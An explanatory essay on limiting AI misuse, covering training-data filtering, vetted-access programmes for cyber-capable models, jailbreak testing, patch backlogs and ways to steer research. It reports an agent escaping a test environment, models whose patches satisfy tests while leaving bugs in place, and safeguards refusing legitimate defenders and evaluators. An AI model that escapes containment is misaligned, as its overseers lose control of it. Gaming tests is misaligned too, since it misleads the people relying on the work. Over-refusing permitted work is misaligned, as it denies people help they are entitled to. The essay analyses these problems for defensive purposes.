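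The general problem, as Rathi and Radford describe it, is that a classifier finds text *about* a subject, but the developer wants to remove whatever makes the model better at a dangerous task. Some of the most useful text for that task may never mention the subject, because models can learn a method of reasoning from other topics, as Goudarzi and colleagues found in mathematics.

Even for biology, where filtering looks more promising, the evidence comes from proxies for dangerous ability. None of these experiments tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and the models were too weak for such a test to be very informative.

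### Looking up what the model never learned

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each answerable from the summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did badly without the summary but well when given it, as did the unfiltered model. An agent that can search the web might therefore regain much of what filtering removed.

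O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the paper doesn't need the model to find it. An amateur who has the paper may still need help understanding it, though. Circuit breaking made their models worse at using such passages, so it complements filtering, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood every attack.

The developer of a closed model could use this weakness by training one filtered model and connecting it to a library of restricted papers only for trusted users. It can also monitor what the model does with other sources. Rathi and Radford expect that a model without the relevant background would have to reason about a dangerous question at length, which would give a monitoring system more to check. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither, and has to assume that users will give the model whatever they can find.

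### Later training and much larger models

After pretraining, developers teach a model to hold conversations, refuse requests and complete long tasks, often with reinforcement learning. The models in *Deep Ignorance* went through none of this. Roland and colleagues don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation between core and modules. If a developer left the modules off during this stage, practice on biology tasks might teach the core some of what had been kept out of it. If the modules were on, the core might come to rely on them and work badly without them.

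The experiments also used small models. The largest had 5 billion weights in Roland and colleagues' tests and 6.9 billion in O'Brien and colleagues', while an open-weight model like Kimi K2.7 Code has a trillion. The trend up to 5 billion is encouraging, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that slip through, or from a handful of examples in a user's request.

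A convincing test would compare two large models, one trained on filtered data and one not, on tasks that matter to an attacker, after both had received all the further training a commercial model gets. Few organisations other than the leading companies could afford it. Several of these companies already mention filtering in the documents they publish with their models, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the effect.

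## Giving a dual-use ability to defenders first

When developers can't separate an ability's good uses from its bad ones, they can still choose who uses it and for what. For example, a company that runs an exploit-writing model can serve a bank's security team and refuse a gang trying to rob the bank. *Differential access* means giving a dual-use ability to vetted users earlier or more fully than to everyone else. So far, companies have applied it mainly to hacking abilities.

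### The reasoning

*Asymmetry by Design*, from June 2025, criticises how developers usually restrict hacking abilities. They consider how criminals might use an ability and then block it, often without checking whether important defenders could use it safely. Determined attackers may still download, steal or build something similar, so the block mostly affects people who obey the rules, and they fall further behind the attackers.

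The proposed approach depends on how dangerous the ability is. For low-risk abilities, developers should *promote access*, for example by publishing the model or subsidising defenders who adopt it. For riskier ones, they should *manage access* by checking who the users are, controlling what each can do, and favouring defenders whose work protects many others, such as software suppliers. If an ability would let ordinary attackers do what state attackers can, developers should *deny access by default* and make exceptions for a few closely monitored defenders.

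Choosing the defenders is hard because those who most need protection, such as regional hospitals, may be least able to use the model safely. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests that a single operator, perhaps a government, could keep the model to itself and run simulated attacks on other organisations. A hospital would then get a list of its weaknesses without using the model.

### Project Glasswing and Fable 5

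On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing together with Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking skill Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model. They could use it to search their own and open-source software for flaws and test their own systems, and they agreed to share lessons where they could.

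On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were also getting access.

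A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The company restricted what people could ask the model instead of who could use it. Classifiers screen each request, and if a user asks for an exploit, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens with most requests about biology and chemistry, and with suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted.

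Anthropic reported that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a paid contest looking for a universal jailbreak (a single trick that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request) and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic concedes that it probably can't prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It hopes to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can catch the attacker first, and it keeps 30 days of traffic partly for that purpose.

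### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI gave far more people access from the start. It had launched a vetting scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. According to Hackread's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber to Boost Defensive Cybersecurity Capabilities*, it released a specialised model a week after Mythos Preview and opened the scheme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

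On 10 August OpenAI split its wider security programme, Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol without the public version's filters, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers GPT-5.6-Cyber to people whose authorised work includes writing exploits. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their activity, restricts what they may do and makes them sign legal statements. From September it also required individuals to log in with a physical security key, which makes their accounts harder to steal.

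OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced requests, such as getting past a login check:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue hardly differs from the public version here because removing the filters doesn't stop the model itself from refusing. A defender who needs to prove that an attack works has to qualify for Red.

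The next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, arrived on 5 November and went first to a small group of approved Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, adds that Google had begun offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails, through a programme called Fairwind. Anthropic had also moved to tiers in October, when it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three levels and put the Glasswing members in one called Specialized Access.

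### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Organisations that search their own code have made the best use of early access. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies also patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Security, which ran on a publicly available model. The Glasswing partners together had found over 10,000 serious flaws, though Anthropic gave no total for repairs.

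Open-source software has done much worse, because someone has to report each flaw to maintainers who are often volunteers. By late May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. The dashboard that Coopersmith publicised that month covers flaws of every severity, and its November version shows what happened over the next 23 weeks:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per week |
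|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

Part of the backlog is not dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that the maintainer of curl assessed 34 such reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but minor ones. Claude also tends to overstate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and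 maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% serious.

The count of repairs is also in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. From September to November, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard gained 208. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic says details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. In the meantime, it publishes a *hash* of each finding, a kind of digital fingerprint. Others can use the hashes to check later that Anthropic didn't alter the record, but not to check how many flaws have been repaired.

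VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if giving defenders a head start had worked, so it is weak evidence either way.

OpenAI's results are even harder to judge. Its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious new flaws in Firefox. They also used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Finding flaws protects people only after someone writes the patches and users install them.

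### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor was very short. The AI Security Institute tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten, which is not a statistically significant difference. According to Neowin, OpenAI announced the rollout of a specialised version of GPT-5.5 on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

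The defenders' head start ends when attackers can use a comparable model without a company stopping them, either because they have broken its safeguards or because someone has published or stolen the weights. A rival's model doesn't end it if the rival also vets its users. Of these routes, the release of open-weight models is the easiest to track. AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag, counted from the announcement on 7 April, puts the end of the head start between early August and early November. This fits Lambert's judgement that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. The first Glasswing partners had begun using the model several weeks before the announcement, so they may have had up to eight months.

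By then the best closed models had improved further. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from 1 December, describes the institute's hardest network so far. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but both Astra models got through in every run they completed. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its quickest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

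The test shows how far the ability can advance in eight months. It doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-run company, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

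If the same lag holds, open-weight models could match Astra in the first half of 2027. Each new generation gives defenders another head start of a few months, but they have to search their software again because a stronger model will find flaws that the last one missed.

### Why repairs have to outpace the spread

The value of a head start, like that of any delay, depends on how many flaws defenders repair before it ends. Suppose it lasts *L* months, users take *d* months to install a patch, maintainers repair *r* flaws a month, and there are *N* flaws to repair. The share closed in time is roughly

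*r*(*L* − *d*)/*N*.

In Anthropic's open-source figures, *r* is about 99 a month and *N* is 5,087. Aspen Digital's median of 43 days for dealing with exploited flaws makes *d* about 1.4 months. With a seven-month head start, maintainers close about 11% of the reported flaws in time. Extending the head start to a year raises this to 21%, while keeping it at seven months and tripling the repair rate raises it to 33%. The share of dangerous flaws closed in time is probably higher, since maintainers can skip false alarms and deal with the worst flaws first.

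This is why the delay helps Mozilla much more than it helps a volunteer. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. (The true average may be longer, because Anthropic gave this figure only six weeks into the programme, when the slowest repairs were unfinished.) Seven months would be plenty of time for a maintainer to fix one flaw, but the flaws queue up. Models can help write patches, but a maintainer still has to check that each patch doesn't break something else.

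Waiting also wastes some effort. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November the ledger listed about 1,700 duplicates. A developer with a limited number of human reviewers might do better to search fewer projects and follow the repairs to completion.

### Small projects and poorer countries

Programmes like Glasswing favour organisations that are already well protected. A company with hundreds of security engineers gets the best model first, while a volunteer who maintains code used in thousands of products gets a large number of bug reports. Even after the June expansion, Anthropic reported partners in only "more than 15 countries". A water company in a country without partners benefits from patches to shared software like Linux but gets no help with its own systems.

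At first, partners also faced limits on sharing what they found. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed this policy in May amid pressure from lawmakers, who argued that the limits could disadvantage smaller organisations.

Both companies have responded with funding. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups at the launch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* later announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help maintainers patch and scan their projects. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a similar OpenAI effort, Patch the Planet, which works with the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) makes the largest commitment, $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services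 in the United States and abroad.

The training and technical support are probably the most useful part. Credits pay for running a model, but small projects mostly lack people with the time to read its output.

### When vetting fails

An approved user may be dishonest, or a thief may take over an honest user's account. The risk grows with the number of users. Suppose a programme has 5,000 users and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing control of their account. The chance of at least one such case in a year is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99%. With 50 users it is about 5%.

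A programme that includes everyone who deserves help will therefore almost certainly let in someone who doesn't. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the strongest cyber tools, and at that scale the initial check can't provide much of the protection. OpenAI's monitoring and security keys make more sense as the main protection, while vetting helps the company know whom to cut off. Stolen weights would end defenders' head start altogether, but a single bad account does limited damage if the company notices it within a day.

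### Who decides

Developers, who have interests of their own, currently choose which defenders get access. An approved security firm gains an advantage over a competitor that is still waiting, and the developer gains a customer. Some applicants are also hard to classify as defenders, such as a government that protects its own networks and breaks into other countries'. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best suited to run this kind of work, but developers still run the programmes.

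Letting a government decide who gets access wouldn't necessarily make access fairer. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The order would have shut out even qualified defenders in allied countries because of their nationality.

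### Safeguards that block honest researchers

The safeguards also block work that the developers want people to do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese model during an attack for the same reason. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes several independent organisations that couldn't fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days. Both problems make it harder for outsiders to find out what the public model can do.

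Anthropic replied that it had deliberately made the safeguards too strict so that it could release the model sooner, and that it would narrow them. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had recently joined the company, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Silicon Canals. The figure of under 5% of sessions is an average across users, so nearly all of a virologist's sessions may set off the classifiers even if a novelist's never do.

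Saxe's case for wide availability with monitoring is strongest here, because a refusal delays the defender whether or not it stops an attacker. The best reply is to make approval quick and predictable. OpenAI's increase from 57.3% to 95.0% of requests completed shows that a developer can remove most of the obstacles for vetted users without removing them for everyone.

### Biology

Anthropic plans similar access for biology, starting with a small number of researchers who can use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards. There is a good case for this access, since Anthropic's own protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Anthropic's models also predicted how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did. Anthropic notes that the same skill could help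 someone design a dangerous virus. A developer could in principle give these researchers a removable virology module, though nobody has shown that this works in a model as capable as Mythos 5.

But a head start helps less against biological threats, because defenses take longer to deploy. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine must be tested and manufactured before people can get it. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was exceptionally fast, and many people in poorer countries waited much longer. If protection takes 11 months and the head start lasts seven, *L* − *d* is negative and defenders finish nothing in time. Attackers also need time to make and spread the virus, which gives defenders longer than this calculation suggests, but a developer still can't count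 on a head start of a few months being enough.

Biologists can't find and fix weaknesses one at a time, as programmers can with software. A researcher who uses a model to discover a new way for a virus to escape immunity can't patch the human immune system, and the discovery itself may be dangerous. Early access to the model would help more with defenses that don't require knowing the particular virus, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or monitoring sewage.

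Access to advanced biology models therefore makes more sense as a way to let medical research continue while general access stays restricted for the long term. Developers have less reason to widen access quickly than in cybersecurity, where thousands of organisations must repair their own systems. They can admit researchers slowly, through institutions that already supervise laboratory work, and keep the programme small enough to monitor closely.

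## Changing what researchers work on

Vetting users and filtering data deal with capabilities the field is already producing. Funders, governments and conferences can also try to change what researchers work on, but they have to compete with strong existing incentives.

### What sets the direction now

Commercial demand is probably the strongest incentive. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model needs customers, and programmers are good customers. Coding ability is also convenient to improve, because a computer can check the results and the company's own engineers benefit from every gain.

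Unfortunately, hacking is just as easy to check and uses many of the same skills. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single automated pipeline that searched the Linux kernel for flaws, confirmed them, assessed whether an attacker could exploit them and wrote patches. One run covered 948 flaws for $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each. An attacker could use every stage except the last. Nobody can realistically ask companies to stop improving their best-selling product, so a funder who worries about hacking has to fund more work on repair instead.

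Computing power limits who can steer AI research. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. A university can still study a small model or one that a company has released, but it can't decide what the leading models are trained to do.

A ready-made dataset also attracts researchers to a subject if they couldn't afford to collect the data themselves. Researchers earn prestige mostly by improving performance. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers and found that 15% explained how the work met a social need and 1% discussed its possible harms.

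### Grants and prizes

A grant is the simplest way to change what researchers work on, but in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers found that even a small change of direction took substantial funding. He studied how biomedical researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. Researchers have equipment, students and reputations tied to their current subject, so a funder may do better with people whose work is already close to the new one.

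Prizes pay for results and let competitors choose the method. The best example in this field is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls it the largest competition so far for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects. During the rounds, the systems could use the internet only for approved commercial language models and what they needed to run, according to one finalist team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025).

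The scoring favoured defence, with up to six points for a working patch and up to two for an input that proved a flaw existed. In the August 2025 final, seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws (*AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) repeats this figure) and supplied patches for 11 of them. The winners, Team Atlanta, received $4 million of the roughly $29.5 million in prizes over the whole competition.

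These are good results for the money, though some of the progress would have come anyway. Eight months after the final, Mythos Preview was finding flaws on a far larger scale, and Anthropic had built it without the incentive of a prize. The competition probably contributed more to repairing flaws than to finding them, because the scoring rewarded repair and companies had less reason to pursue it. It also made the work widely available by requiring finalists to publish their systems. Criminals can download those systems too, but if a system relies on a commercial model, the company that runs the model can observe the user.

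### Guaranteed purchases

A buyer can also promise in advance to pay for a product that doesn't exist yet or that firms don't make enough of. In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to buy pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. But suitable vaccines were already close to reaching the market, so the promise probably did more to expand production than to change what scientists studied.

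Verified software might suit this approach. Suppose a group of governments promised $200,000 for each of 500 widely used libraries, payable only if someone proved the library secure and kept the proof up to date for five years. The promise would cost at most $100 million, and nothing if nobody succeeded. The governments wouldn't have to guess which team would do best. However, they would need to define "secure" precisely, because a firm paid only to prove that a library won't crash will ignore logic bugs.

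### New benchmarks

A benchmark, or standard test, can redirect research for very little money because it gives every developer a score to beat. The effect wears off as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results.

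Some tests become obsolete much faster. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's Astra models beat the AI Security Institute's newest simulated network as soon as it was in use. A funder who wants to steer research with benchmarks therefore has to keep paying for new ones. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, called for proposals for better capability tests, arguing that companies' and governments' safety commitments increasingly depend on such tests and that the existing ones weren't good enough.

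Software repair needs a better benchmark too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change what the program did. Both models had low success rates. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place. Six hard cases can't establish how well models patch ordinary flaws.

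Existing benchmarks can reward this kind of patch. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that tools can stop a crash without fixing the bug, and that scores often don't reflect the difference. In the earlier example of the overlong name, a model could reject the one 101-character name in the test and leave the program vulnerable to every other overlong name. A better benchmark would keep several such inputs secret and test the patch on all of them. Developers who trained models to do well on it would improve a skill that defenders need more than attackers do, although a model that learns to repair flaws properly may also get better at exploiting them.

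### Impact statements and publication rules

Conferences have some influence because machine learning researchers need publications for their careers. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. Reviewers could refer a paper for a separate ethics review. The conference rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. The next year it replaced the statement with a checklist. The conference later added a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, but authors can answer "no" and still have their paper accepted.

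A statement written just before submission can change how researchers describe their work, but by then the research is mostly done. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review stepped in earlier, withholding certain AI grants until applicants had discussed possible harms with a panel and planned for them. Bernstein and colleagues (2021) reported that 58% of the researchers they surveyed thought the process had influenced their project's design. This is encouraging, though it relies on self-reports, and a changed design may still produce the same capability.

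Another weakness of publication rules is that they only affect people who want to publish. Having a paper rejected is a serious problem for a university student, but not for a company that keeps its best training methods secret and sells access to the model. Stricter rules could encourage companies to publish less, which would slow the spread of dangerous methods but also make outside scrutiny harder.

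### The Singapore Consensus

Researchers can also agree on a list of problems worth solving. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) came out of a meeting that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including employees of competing companies. It covers technical safety research and says that investment has to speed up to keep pace with commercially driven growth in capabilities. It focuses particularly on "areas of mutual interest", where rivals gain by sharing results. It compares these to air safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information even though they compete for customers.

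This is a sensible way to get around competition, because a company loses little by sharing a better test for dangerous abilities, and everyone suffers if a badly tested model causes a disaster. The approach works less well for research that would reduce a company's sales.

The 2026 edition put more weight on misuse. The 2025 edition had grouped research under risk assessment, development and control, with society's resilience as one topic under control. The contributors made resilience a fourth heading in 2026 because misuse was growing. Their priorities include AI tools that favour defenders, faster patching, shared filters for training data and wider screening of DNA orders. They also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them.

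An agenda that offers no funding mostly helps people who already want to do the work. It can show a new funder where experts see gaps, and it gives a researcher some support for an unfashionable proposal. Nobody has shown that either edition led a significant number of researchers to change subjects.

### The economics of directed technical change

Economists have studied how incentives affect the kind of technology people develop, as well as the amount. Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that can use clean or dirty inputs, such as solar power and coal. Scientists work on whichever pays better. In a simplified form,

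profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = price ratio × market ratio × knowledge ratio.

The first ratio compares the prices of the two inputs, the second compares the sizes of their markets, and the third compares how advanced the technologies already are. The third matters because researchers build on earlier work, so the technology that is ahead tends to attract more research and get further ahead.

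Suppose clean power sells for 1.5 times the price of dirty power, but has a quarter of the market and a third of the accumulated knowledge. Clean research is then one-eighth as profitable as dirty research (1.5 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.125), so almost every scientist chooses dirty research. A government would have to make clean research eight times as rewarding to change that. Once clean technology catches up and wins a larger market, clean research becomes the more profitable choice, and scientists keep working on it without a subsidy.

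When the two inputs are close substitutes, a temporary push is therefore enough, but waiting makes it longer and more expensive. Acemoglu and colleagues favour combining a tax on pollution with subsidies for clean research. Evidence from the car industry supports part of this. Aghion and colleagues found in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) that firms facing higher fuel prices patented more clean technology, and that firms with a history of dirty inventions tended to keep producing them.

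Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz applied similar reasoning to AI and jobs in *Steering Technological Progress*. They asked which inventions a government should encourage to raise workers' incomes, such as those that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. In their model, steering is more valuable when the social safety net works badly, because it is harder to compensate people who lose out. If machines make human labour worth very little, steering towards jobs loses its value and redistribution becomes the better policy.

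Their first result applies fairly well to misuse, although that isn't their subject. Steering research is worth more where society is bad at dealing with harm after it happens. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer, so it may not be worth redirecting much research to prevent one. The case is stronger for pandemics, because nobody can reverse them.

### How far the comparison with clean energy holds

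Solar power succeeded partly because it meets the same demand as coal. A kettle works equally well on electricity from either, so buyers switched once solar was cheap enough. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 guaranteed solar producers a price far above the market rate for 20 years. This led people to buy early panels that few would otherwise have bought, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply.

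No such substitute exists for a coding model. A government could subsidise a coding model that is bad at writing exploits, but nobody yet knows how to make such a model as good as others at everything else.

Spillover also weakens the effect of a subsidy. If a government pays for research on automated repair that raises defenders' ability by 10 points and attackers' by 6, defenders gain only 4 points relative to attackers. Solar subsidies don't have this problem. Taxing the harm is also harder than taxing carbon emissions, because an official can estimate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns but can't measure how much crime a particular model will cause.

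The comparison works better for the products that AI attacks or protects. *Memory-safe* programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most errors in which a program writes data to the wrong part of memory. They meet the same demand as older languages, since phone users don't care which language their software is written in. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, after its programmers began writing most new code in safer languages. A subsidy for translating old programs into these languages would favour defenders however good attackers' models became, although it wouldn't stop attacks that use stolen passwords or logic bugs.

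### If others will do it anyway

The main objection to steering by abstaining is that someone else will do the work. *Governance of superintelligence*, which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote while leading OpenAI, makes a version of this argument. It says superintelligence would be difficult to stop because its benefits are so large, its cost falls every year and more groups are trying to build it. Even a global surveillance system might not be enough to stop it. This argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue its work, though it could still be correct.

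Past cases suggest that research can be steered away from some technologies. Sandberg describes how, in 1996, the US Congress cut off federal money for research that destroys human embryos. Private funders continued, several states paid for the work to keep scientists from leaving, and the field carried on in other countries. By contrast, bans on human reproductive cloning have held, mainly because few people want it. A treaty also banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low.

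Sandberg concludes that bans also work better when demand is low and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. A US law against online gambling, for example, had some success because it stopped banks and card companies from processing the payments. By these criteria, coding ability is a poor candidate for a ban because it is in high demand and has many developers. Mirror bacteria are a much better candidate, since few laboratories could make them and there is no large market for them.

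"Someone else will do it" can mean several things. Suppose laboratory A expects to develop a dangerous ability in 12 months. The effect of abstaining is how much it delays the date when anyone first has the ability.

| Situation | First arrival if A continues | First arrival if A abstains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| B needs 15 months by itself | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| B needs only 10 months | Month 10 | Month 10 | None |
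| B would take 20 months without A's published method | Month 12 | Month 20 | 8 months |
| A's team leaves and joins B | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month |
| A and B both abstain, and C needs 24 months | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |

In the second row, abstaining changes only who has the ability, because A goes without it and B gets it on the same day as before. In the first row, abstaining also delays the ability by three months, but B then has it first, and if B is much less careful than A, the delay may not be worth it. The third row is the best case for a single laboratory. A group whose published work speeds up the whole field can cause a real delay by changing subject or keeping a method private.

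The number of competitors matters a great deal. Suppose *n* laboratories work independently, each is equally likely to succeed at any moment, and each would take an average of *T* months alone. The first success then comes after *T*/*n* months on average. If one laboratory drops out, it comes after *T*/(*n* − 1) months, so the average delay is

*T*/(*n*(*n* − 1)).

If *T* is 60 months, the delay is 30 months with two laboratories, 3 months with five and about 20 days with ten. Real laboratories copy each other and differ in skill, so the formula is only a rough guide. But it explains why the same decision can be important in an obscure branch of virology and almost pointless in coding.

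Funding can add beneficial research without much slowing the work that researchers leave, because other people may replace them there. Suppose a funder spends $10 million on 20 projects in automated repair, and 12 of them would have found money elsewhere. The other eight would not have happened, so each added project costs $1.25 million rather than the apparent $500,000. Three of the eight teams would otherwise have been improving coding agents. Companies soon hire other people for that work, so progress on coding agents hardly slows, but the eight extra repair projects still exist.

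A funder can therefore expect to achieve more by adding neglected research than by drawing researchers away from popular work. If a rival copies a good repair tool, that adds to the benefit. German subsidies worked this way by making solar panels cheaper, which gave other countries a reason to buy them without a treaty.

### Limits that every laboratory would accept

A joint agreement to hold back would answer the replacement objection, at least among those who sign. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed one in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

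In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared rules would keep cautious laboratories from falling behind. When an agent escaped from a test environment in September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems a little harsh for a first proposal, but nobody could enforce it as it stands.

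The suggested yardstick comes from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gave the fragments that actually came next in a text probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

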